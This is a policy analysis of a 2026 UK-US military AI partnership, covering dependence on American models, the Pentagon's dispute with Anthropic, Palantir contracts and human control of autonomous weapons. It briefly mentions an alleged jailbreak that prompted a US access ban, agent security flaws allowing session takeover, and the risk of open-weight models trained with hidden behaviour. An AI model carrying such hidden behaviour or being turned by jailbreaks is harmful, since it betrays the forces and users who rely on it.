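A close defence relationship could help Britain act as a broker. British officials who work with the Americans every week will know which proposals have a chance and whom to call. If anyone in Washington suspects that Britain wants to slow American AI down, Burnham can point to the partnership as evidence that Britain is trying to use more of it. A broker does not have to be neutral. The United States was already Israel's main arms supplier when it brokered the 1978 Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt, and its closeness to Israel was one reason Egypt wanted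 it involved.

But the United States could pressure Israel and offer both countries large amounts of aid. Britain has no comparable influence over Washington. It wants American models for its armed forces and American cooperation on its defences, so it has more to lose from an argument than Trump does. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether British negotiators would push for a rule that the White House disliked.

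Downing Street presented the partnership as a way to deter adversaries and keep a technological edge. Chinese officials may also be reluctant to share information about their best models through a process led by Britain while it builds military AI with their main rival. Britain could propose excluding military systems from the compact, as the European Union did with its AI Act, but the same commercial models often serve both civilian and military users.

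Burnham's critics pointed to an initiative on global AI rules that Britain did not sign. Norway and Finland led it, and more than 20 countries backed it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, told reporters that these countries were Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government wanted to stay "in lock step" with the United States partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. But he saw no reason why Britain could not sign and then help broker an agreement with Washington (Hits Radio). Burnham said the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

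Britain faced a similar choice in February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Starmer's government said it wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. A second refusal makes it harder for Burnham to persuade other countries that Britain is independent of Washington on AI.

The partnership probably makes little difference to Britain's reputation. Every G20 government already knows that Britain shares intelligence and nuclear technology with the United States, and AUKUS is a much bigger military commitment than an agreement between two AI offices. Burnham's lack of leverage is the more serious weakness. If he can get Trump to accept even a modest rule on incident reporting, few people will mind that he did so as an ally.

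### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two countries also have civilian agreements on AI. The broadest is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology. On AI, the governments planned joint research, policies that favour innovation and closer work between their testing institutes. American technology companies promised £31 billion of private investment in Britain at about the same time.

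The technology deal is a non-binding memorandum of understanding that takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. The United States suspended it in December 2025, reportedly out of frustration with British positions on trade, including food standards and a tax on digital services. The two governments may have revived the deal since.

The suspension is a warning for the defence partnership because it had little to do with AI and British researchers could not have prevented it. Military cooperation has usually been better protected from trade disputes, since different departments run it and both countries' forces rely on it every day. But a new project without a budget or a signed text would be easier for Washington to pause than an intelligence exchange that has run since the 1940s.

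### Cooperation between the testing institutes

The two governments' AI safety institutes have worked together for longer. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that the institutes would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. Later that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

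Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They kept working with the same companies. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

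The British institute still had access to the best American models in autumn 2026, as its hacking tests on GPT-6.2 Astra show. The companies provide that access, so it does not depend on the defence partnership or prove that the two institutes are still testing models together. However, Taskforce RAID and the CDAO could ask the institutes to test a commercial model before using it in joint software, since staff on both sides have already agreed on methods and compared results.

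## The argument over dependence on the United States

Most of the commercial models that Taskforce RAID and the CDAO might use come from American companies, and the US government can order those companies to stop serving foreigners. It did so in June 2026, and by 13 June nobody in Britain could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Knighton had used in a speech on 10 June to show how quickly AI was improving.

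The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. *Britain cut off from advanced AI after Trump ban* (Galbraith, 2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and that Anthropic said it could comply only by blocking everyone, including Americans. Downing Street lobbied the White House for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026).

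Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes the brief shutoff as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Reiners argues that the White House could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. That is probably right about the motive, but losing planning software for a week would disrupt a headquarters whatever Washington intended.

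Downing Street announced the partnership three months later without mentioning any guarantee of access to American models. The European Union's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, made such a guarantee his main request when he signed a declaration on AI supply chains in Washington, but he left without even an informal promise.

### What Britain could lose, and how quickly

Britain depends on the United States in several ways, and losing some kinds of US support would cause harm much sooner than losing others. The timings below are rough inferences from how each kind of technology works.

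| What Britain relies on | How it could lose it | When it would notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | A company closes the account, or Washington bans foreign access | At once if the model runs on the company's computers, over months if Britain holds a copy | Another company's model, or one that anyone can download |
| Cloud computing | A company suspends the service | Within hours | British-owned data centres, after a long move |
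| Chips | Washington refuses an export licence | Over years, because installed chips keep working | Very few, since the main alternatives are also American or Chinese |
| Software updates | The maker or Washington stops sending them | Over weeks to years | Often none, if Britain cannot change the code |
| Data | Washington stops sharing it | At once for live intelligence | British sensors, European and Ukrainian data |
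| Export permission | Washington refuses a transfer | At once for new transfers | Designs without American parts |
| Weapons | Washington stops selling or resupplying them | When stocks run low | British or European weapons, in some cases |

The risk of relying on American AI models depends mainly on where they run. If a model runs in an American company's data centre, the company can cut off British access immediately. A copy on a British military network would keep working, but it would soon fall behind newer models. If the trend in cyber tasks that Knighton cited continued, after a year without updates the British copy could handle tasks between a fifth and an eighth as long as the newest model could.

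Switching to another American supplier would help if Britain fell out with one company, but not if Washington restricted them all. The other option is an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw because anyone can download and run it. Reiners expects Europeans to find Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi tempting, because they are cheap and perform about as well as American ones. They would be an awkward choice for protecting British cables from hostile states. The Ministry of Defence could run one on a closed network to stop data from leaking, but its engineers would struggle to prove that the developers had not trained in hidden behaviour.

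The United States can also cut off live intelligence overnight. It stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Britain is better placed than Ukraine was because it has its own satellites, submarines and listening stations. Atlantic Net should add more sensors in the waters most important to Britain's cables.

Britain would have more time to adapt to losing American weapons. If the United States stopped supplying the Mk 48 torpedo, British submarines would still have Spearfish, but anyone who had designed an uncrewed submarine around the Mk 48 would have to start the design again.

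It also matters whether the supplier or the US government cuts Britain off. Britain can negotiate a contract that requires a company to give a year's notice, hand over its documentation or leave a working copy behind. But an American company will obey an American export order whatever it has promised the Ministry of Defence. Only the US government can promise not to intervene, and a later administration could withdraw that promise.

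A joint programme to watch undersea cables would depend mainly on AI models, cloud computing and data, which Britain could lose faster than other parts of the defence relationship. If the United States withdrew support for older parts, such as missiles and aircraft, Britain would usually have months or years to react.

### The F-35 "kill switch"

Much of the British debate about American control concerns the F-35, the fighter that the Royal Air Force and Royal Navy fly from aircraft carriers. Fox wrote in *America is now the unreliable partner*, a comment piece for the Independent, that the US command claims to have a "kill switch" over the radars and software of British F-35s and of the European-built Typhoon, but that Whitehall officials dispute this.

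People use "kill switch" to mean either a hidden function that would let someone disable a working aircraft remotely (a hard switch) or the withdrawal of the maintenance and software support that keeps the aircraft useful (a soft switch).

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, told a House of Lords committee that as far as he could discover, there was no hard switch for disabling the F-35. According to UK Defence Journal, he reasoned that American forces fly the F-35 too, so a built-in way to disable it would be "an enormous vulnerability" for them if an enemy found it. This is a better argument than the lack of evidence alone, because an outsider would struggle to find a secret function in millions of lines of code.

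Bronk thought the soft version was possible in theory and would make operations difficult over time. If 5% of the working aircraft became unusable each month without American parts and software support (an invented rate), about 74% would still be flying after six months and 54% after a year. Losing support might therefore hardly affect a short operation but could be disastrous in a long war. The aircraft that still flew would also have increasingly outdated software.

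Fox illustrates this reliance on support with a British F-35 that suffered a mechanical failure over the Indian Ocean and diverted to Kerala in India. By Fox's account, its systems wiped themselves automatically there, and American software engineers took weeks to restore them. If so, the aircraft was stuck because the right specialists were far away, not because someone in Washington had turned it off.

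Sophy Antrobus of King's College London, who spoke to the same committee, was more worried about complexity than American malice. She cited research that put the F-35's software at about nine million lines of code, compared with two million for the older F-22. With so many organisations contributing, she said, an "incompetent individual" could cause as much trouble as a hostile government. She also warned that because Britain buys far fewer aircraft than the United States, its requests for upgrades and new weapons go "further down the pile", which is a milder form of dependence than a kill switch but affects allies even in peacetime.

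Bronk argued that people who worry about the switch have missed a larger problem. If relations were bad enough for Washington to cut off F-35 support, it would also have stopped resupplying Britain with munitions and closed its command systems to British forces. He wants Britain and its European allies to take on particular tasks that they now expect America to do for them, such as attacking Russian air defences. Building forces that could fight against American wishes would be much harder. In RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), he estimated that complete independence would probably take "a decade of vast investment".

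The F-35 is an imperfect guide to AI, though. An aircraft in a British hangar can take off without permission, while someone using a model in an American data centre needs the company to answer every request. The company could therefore cut off access without a hidden off switch.

The June ban also weakens the idea that the United States would never hurt itself to cut off its allies, because it blocked American customers as well as British ones, at least briefly. Bronk may still be right that Washington would not sabotage its own fighters, since it has had decades to learn what the alliance gains from shared aircraft, but it has much less experience with AI.

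### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has had its own argument about relying on a supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions conflicted with the "any lawful use" condition in Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026.

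Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

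The designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon continue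 removing the models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

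Anthropic refused to change its terms, and the Pentagon then ordered its own staff to stop using Claude, so the dispute was not a simple case of a company cutting off a military. It still gives an idea of how long it takes to replace a model. Officials who thought Claude was a serious security risk allowed up to six months to remove it. Replacing a model involves finding each program that uses it, connecting another model, testing the results and retraining the users.

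The Pentagon also had alternatives. Google and xAI already supplied models for GenAI.mil, so office staff could switch easily, but replacing a model inside a classified planning system would have been harder.

Britain would have fewer options in the same position. The Pentagon is a very large customer, can threaten to exclude a company from its whole supply chain, and is backed by American law. The Ministry of Defence could stop buying from an American company, but it would struggle to change the company's rules. It would have even less influence if the US government ordered the company to stop supplying the ministry.

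The case could also affect the partnership more directly. If British engineers built a joint detection program around Claude, the CDAO could not use the program while the designation stood. A dispute between the US government and Anthropic may therefore force Taskforce RAID to avoid a model that Britain is content to use.

Katsas's reasoning also supports British worries about American suppliers. The US government persuaded two judges that a supplier's ability to alter a model after the military had adopted it could be a national security risk. British forces would face the same risk with any American model that its maker continued to update, and the maker would answer to a foreign government.

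### Palantir and the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence agreed a strategic partnership with Palantir, the American company behind Maven, in September 2025. That December, it awarded Palantir a £240 million contract without competition. The contract is worth more than twice Taskforce RAID's whole allocation.

The Ministry of Defence failed to publish its £240m contract with Palantir. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a department must publish a contract within 90 days or state that it is withholding the document for security or commercial reasons. Amin (2026) reports in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the ministry did neither and later blamed an administrative error. It had issued a note offering a redacted copy on request.

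Around the same time, Palantir was leading a review of how the ministry buys software. Amin and Geoghegan obtained the details through freedom of information requests and reported them in *Revealed* (2026), for their newsletter, Democracy for Sale. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, presented the review's findings to the defence minister Luke Pollard in February 2026. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright.

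The review urged officials to cut paperwork, which small British companies would welcome too. But it also recommended expanding existing contracts without a new competition. That mostly helps companies that already have large contracts, and Palantir has one of the largest.

Palantir's software sits between an organisation's data and the people who use it. If the company left, the ministry should still have its data, but staff would lose the screens, links between records and automatic steps they had built up over several years. The longer they used the software, the more they would have to rebuild, so a contract can become hard to end even if nobody hides or deletes any data.

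In June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, who were looking at the whole public sector, called Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). They urged the health service to use a break clause in its Palantir contract in 2027, and listed Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the suppliers they said the state relies on too heavily. They also asked the government to define technological sovereignty more clearly.

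Ministers have not given a full answer on defence. In November the Labour MP Clive Lewis asked the Foreign Office whether it had considered the implications of decisions in France, Switzerland and the German army to stop using or exclude Palantir on security grounds. The Foreign Office replied that it had no Palantir contracts and so had made no assessment (UK Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026). That is reasonable for the Foreign Office, but another department holds the large Palantir contract.

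A practical argument for Palantir is that British forces may find it easier to share alerts with the CDAO and NATO, which both use Maven, if they have similar tools. The partnership is meant to produce interoperable systems, and buying the same products is often the easiest way to do that. However, it also exposes both countries to the risks of relying on the same supplier.

### Who has criticised the partnership itself

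Most of the public criticism concerns American technology in general, and much of it came before Burnham announced the partnership. Between the June ban and that announcement, Tom Tugendhat, a former Conservative security minister, told the Telegraph that AI was "the new competition for sovereignty", and Andrew Griffith, the shadow business secretary, called the ban "a disaster for Britain". Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argued in July that Britain could not rely on allies and needed to build much more of its own technology.

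The clearest criticism that mentions the partnership is *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), which War on the Rocks published three weeks after the announcement. Cole and Wilkinson report that people in Westminster are worried about a "kill switch" and that some policymakers fear Britain is deepening its dependence on an untrustworthy ally. They do not name the policymakers, so it is hard to tell how widespread the fear is.

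Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology and do not ask Burnham to abandon the partnership. They think the government can still develop military AI responsibly, but warn that rapid investment without mandatory testing, openness and other safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also describe the agreement with Ukraine, which will give British developers battlefield data from a source other than the United States.

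Few, if any, MPs seem to have publicly attacked the partnership itself for making Britain dependent on the United States. This may be because its work has no budget, named supplier or published agreement, which makes it harder to object to than a £240 million contract.

The Russian state-owned outlet Sputnik immediately linked the partnership to dependence on the United States, with the 23 September headline *UK Ties Critical Infrastructure Defence More Closely to US AI Systems*. The article mostly quoted Burnham's speech and gave no evidence that Britain would use American systems, whereas Downing Street had described AI developed in both countries. Moscow benefits when Britons distrust the alliance, so the headline is poor evidence of a problem, although British critics with no sympathy for Russia have similar concerns.

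### The case for accepting some dependence

Dependence on the United States gives Britain access to the strongest models, which are American. Knighton argued in June that forces slow to adopt such models would lose. A British-only policy would protect the country from an American shutoff, but Britain would have to give up the best models immediately. For many tasks, it would make more sense to use a better model now and keep a weaker one in reserve.

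The United States would also lose something if it cut Britain off, because British factories make components that American aircraft need. Antrobus told the Lords committee that the F-35's supply network is so interwoven that no member, including the United States, would benefit from restricting parts of it. The dependence is more one-sided in AI, because no large American military model relies on a British component in the same way. Britain's best equivalents are sonar recordings from its own waters, the AI Security Institute's testing skills and people who know the North Atlantic well.

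In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop AI and other high technology without giving up its autonomy or its alliance with the United States. Tinline accepts, however, that using the most advanced American technology reduces Britain's sovereignty.

That seems right for much of the work the partnership might do. British companies can write software that sorts sonar data, and British officers can decide how to respond to an alert. The argument is less convincing for the largest AI models and the chips that run them, which cost far more than anything in the Defence Investment Plan's AI budget. Britain cannot build everything itself, but the two aims are compatible if ministers choose carefully what to build at home.

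Britain's supply of AI companies is another limit. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the Defence Sub-Committee inquiry *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) that the country had just under 3,500 of them. Between 75% and 80% were small businesses or start-ups, and only about one start-up in five or six survived beyond four years. She described a "very thin layer of resilience" if the armed forces suddenly needed more. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, compared the situation to having a Formula One team but no Toyota.

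### Testing models independently

*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, argues that Britain worries too much about where its data is held. A model can run in a British data centre on British data and still fail in ways that only its maker understands. On this view, the armed forces control a system only if they can check for themselves what it does.

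The article recommends checking whether an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a program assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 sonar contacts being a submarine, about 90 of them should be submarines. An officer needs to know if only 60 are before sending a frigate. The article also recommends deliberately trying to fool systems and testing them in conditions unlike those they were trained on. It warns that the available testers are too few and too scattered for the more than 400 AI projects under way in the ministry.

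The article uses the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as its example. The two sides disagreed about whether current models were reliable enough for autonomous weapons and had no shared way to settle the question. Better tests might have narrowed that disagreement but would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, which testing cannot settle.

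Testing also cannot keep a model running after its supplier withdraws it. Britain has some of the best model testers in the world, but they need access to the models. For a time, the Trump administration was able to limit that access by asking American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

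Independent testing is still worth paying for. It helps with ordinary mistakes, which are far more likely than a deliberate shutoff, and officials need it to judge whether a substitute is good enough. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says that an AI system's behaviour can change after delivery, and that buying one depends on rights to the data and models behind it. The ministry could ask for the right to keep a working copy, or to export its records in a format a competitor's software can read. Those rights cost least before the ministry signs the contract.

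### Swapping one model for another

The government's most direct attempt to reduce dependence on a single supplier is Sovereign Harness, Arondite's £3.1 million project to build a software layer for swapping AI models.

The Cabinet Office did not describe the engineering, but a harness of this kind usually translates between a planning program and whichever model is connected. The program sends each request in one standard format, and the harness converts it for the model, then converts the answer back. If a supplier withdraws its model, engineers can connect another without rewriting the planning program.

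This would have been useful in June, when two models disappeared but others stayed available. It would also help the ministry negotiate, since a supplier is less likely to raise its price if the customer can leave in a week.

But two models that fit the same connection can behave differently. If the ship detector in the earlier example were replaced by one that wrongly flagged 3% of innocent ships instead of 1%, staff would have about 300 false alarms a month to deal with instead of 100. Engineers would have to adjust and retest the program before anyone relied on it, and security officials might have to approve the new model for a secret network. The harness makes it quick to connect a new model, but testing and approval could still take weeks.

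Being able to swap models also does not remove dependence on the underlying equipment. If every model on the list runs on the same American cloud service, losing that service stops them all. One export order could cover several American companies at once. The harness cannot replace missing satellite data or supply new chips, and it has no bearing on whether Washington approves the sale of a torpedo.

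Older British military computer systems can keep a new AI model from reaching the records it needs to analyse, whichever country supplies the model. Noah Sylvia, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots'* (2026), says that some essential military programs are decades old and "don't connect to each other".

The forces would also come to depend on Arondite. That dependence is easier to manage because the company is British and works under British law, but it is small, and many young companies fail. Winners of the government's scheme keep the intellectual property they create. This attracts good companies, but a foreign buyer could later acquire one along with its technology. Ministers can block such a sale on national security grounds if they notice the risk and are willing to act against the investors' wishes.

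Researchers from University College London and Oxford founded the other first-round winner, Doubleword, in 2021. It will receive £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months. No foreign supplier could switch off a model that the government had already downloaded. The Cabinet Office did not say which models Doubleword would provide or whether the armed forces would use them. The computers may contain American chips, but those would keep working after an export ban.

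The two projects together cost £5.1 million. The whole Sovereign AI procurement scheme has a budget of £180 million, three-quarters of the value of the ministry's contract with Palantir. The scheme can pay for useful reserves and connections but is far too small to replace the American technology that British forces already use.

Design choices that neither government has published will determine how much the partnership adds to this dependence. If each country runs its own copy of a joint program, the British copy will keep working after a dispute, but if both use a shared service in an American data centre, Britain may lose access. Taskforce RAID could test its dependence by turning off every American service for a day during an exercise and checking whether staff can still track a suspicious ship.

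## Human control and oversight of the military AI involved

Neither government has published rules for the partnership, so Taskforce RAID and the CDAO will each work under their own country's policy on military AI. Both countries' best-known rules concern weapons. Software that detects ships near cables mostly falls outside them, although forces could later connect it to a weapon.

### What the British rule permits

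The British rule comes from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. It does not ban AI in weapons.

Specialists distinguish between a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches the machine and can stop it. The British phrase requires neither. An officer could comply by approving every shot or, in some circumstances, probably by deciding beforehand where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may fire.

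British ships already carry Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends them against missiles. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision, according to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a House of Lords committee. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so requiring a person to approve each burst would make the gun nearly useless. Also, few harmless objects fly towards a warship at that speed.

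In 2024 the UK government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined these as weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability, so its statement depends on the same undefined phrase as the rule.

The rule requires some human involvement in such weapons, but an outsider cannot use it to predict how much the ministry would accept. Drone Wars UK calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which goes a little too far. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but they declined.

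Other governments have used firmer language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### The American directive and its rewrite

The American equivalent, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had not made clear what level is appropriate or who decides. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the UK's "context-appropriate", so neither country's wording is clearly better.

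The United States has a more detailed public procedure, set out in a Department of Defense directive. Weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow people to end an engagement, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. Senior officials review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Breaking Defense reported that these officials can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

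President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, nineteen days before Burnham announced the partnership. It is unclear whether the department met it, so British officials may be basing their plans on a text that has changed or soon will.

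Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a hurried update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). British forces operate beside American ones, so they would also be at risk from friendly fire.

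Congress may limit how far the department can go. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to Small Wars Journal, a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would write the 2023 directive into law. If it survives into the final act, a defence secretary could not loosen the directive alone.

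### When one system has to satisfy both countries

Each country will apply its own policy to its own forces, and no joint authority will rule on what a British and American system may do. In January 2026 an MP asked about the use of the chatbot Grok on American military networks and its effect on joint operations. Pollard replied that how the Department of War manages technology in its own systems "is a matter for them", and that Britain has its own rules for British systems.

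The simplest solution is to build the stricter control into shared systems and let each country decide when to use it. Suppose the two navies developed an armed underwater drone that could pick its own targets. Engineers could include a setting that makes the drone wait for an officer's approval. The British could leave the setting on permanently, while the Americans could switch it off in some wartime areas.

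That arrangement becomes harder to maintain when the two forces share data. A British sensor might find a submarine, a joint program might label it hostile, and an American drone might fire without human approval. British officers would have supplied the information but had no part in the decision. Before sharing data, the ministry would need to decide whether it may be used to support an attack that the ministry's own policy would not allow.

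Britain could not assume that a weapon had passed the American senior review, because the United States can waive it. Frequent American software updates would also force British testers to repeat some of their tests each time or let the British and American versions become different.

CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it, as a weapon system. This would bring more of the partnership's likely work under the rules for weapon systems. A program that labels ships, for example, is not a weapon, but an officer who has twenty seconds to act on its label may exercise little judgment of their own.

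### Pressure to loosen the rules

Al Carns, armed forces minister in Starmer's government, told the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Riga on 27 May 2026 that there must always be a human in the loop. He then said that forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries will not care about having one. He insisted that this was consistent with British policy.

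Carns had a point about consistency, since the 2022 rule never required a person to approve every attack, as Phalanx shows. But his two sentences contradict each other, because there is not always a human in the loop if forces may remove the human when circumstances demand it. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, which would go well beyond what Carns said on the record. In February, the government had begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems.

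The military argument for more autonomy is strongest where communications fail. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming must turn back, crash or continue by itself, and a force that allows only the first two will lose many drones. The same argument applies under water, where an operator may be out of contact for hours even without jamming.

But jamming can also cause an autonomous weapon to make mistakes. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the drones, which were meant for a Russian oil site, might have locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. If so, a friendly country's autonomous weapons damaged the kind of infrastructure that the partnership is supposed to protect.

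According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago, after AI had identified the targets. In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war in Ukraine (Cole and Wilkinson). Governments were due to meet in Geneva in mid-November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

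Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing humans from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. International law experts also said that no British commitment explicitly bans removing them. Ministers could therefore loosen the practice of keeping humans involved without changing a law, or even the policy's wording.

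Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets in May that "Decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", as Rocco reports in *VP Vance Calls for Human Control Over Lethal Weapons in AI Era*. Taken literally, that would rule out weapons that the American directive allows. A vice president is not in the military chain of command, but British negotiators could quote Vance if the Americans objected to a human approval step in a joint system.

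### Who checks British military AI

Before a new weapon enters service, Britain must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires this review. Ministry of Defence lawyers carry it out, and the ministry does not publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

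Lawyers reviewing a weapon consider, among other things, whether forces could distinguish soldiers from civilians when using it. Commanders must also take feasible precautions before each attack. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* describes both duties as requiring human judgement. A legal review of a gun can remain valid for decades, but a software update may change which objects an AI weapon attacks. The ministry must then decide whether the change is large enough to need another review.

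AI that is not part of a weapon, such as a cable-monitoring program, still has to meet the Ministry of Defence's internal rules. The main ones are in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. It also covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

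Each major defence organisation now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The Ministry of Defence also set up an ethics advisory panel in 2021, which its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes as a source of advice, scrutiny and challenge. As an advisory body, the panel can advise against a project but cannot veto it.

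All of these people work for the ministry or advise it. Parliament is the main outside check, but it depends on what ministers choose to disclose. MPs can ask questions and hold inquiries, but they do not vote on individual weapons or see the legal reviews. A committee can find out that a policy exists far more easily than it can find out whether a particular unit followed it.

### Where the checks are weak

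The UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates, according to the result of a freedom-of-information request reported on 13 November 2026 in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). Ministers had told Parliament in April that officials could use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation but remained responsible for the final text (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

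This is weak evidence about weapons because it concerns office documents. If a tool turned out to invent legal references, officials would have no central list of the documents to recheck, though the ministry does not need a central record of every official who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. The arrangement also relies on one person noticing the machine's mistake, as forces do in targeting.

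*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, identifies secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards as threats to human control. The reliance on contractors is most relevant to undersea cables, because a company will run Atlantic Net's sensors under the navy's direction. Its engineers may therefore decide which sounds the software discards before a naval officer sees anything, in which case the officer would make the final decision only about the contacts that remain.

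Drone Wars UK believes its list of 26 military AI programmes is the first of its kind to be made public. The ministry refused to give the group any details of three Royal Air Force programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The refusals are better evidence of secrecy than of a loss of human control. Several of the listed programmes, including Sapient, the common format for counter-drone sensors, are not weapons.

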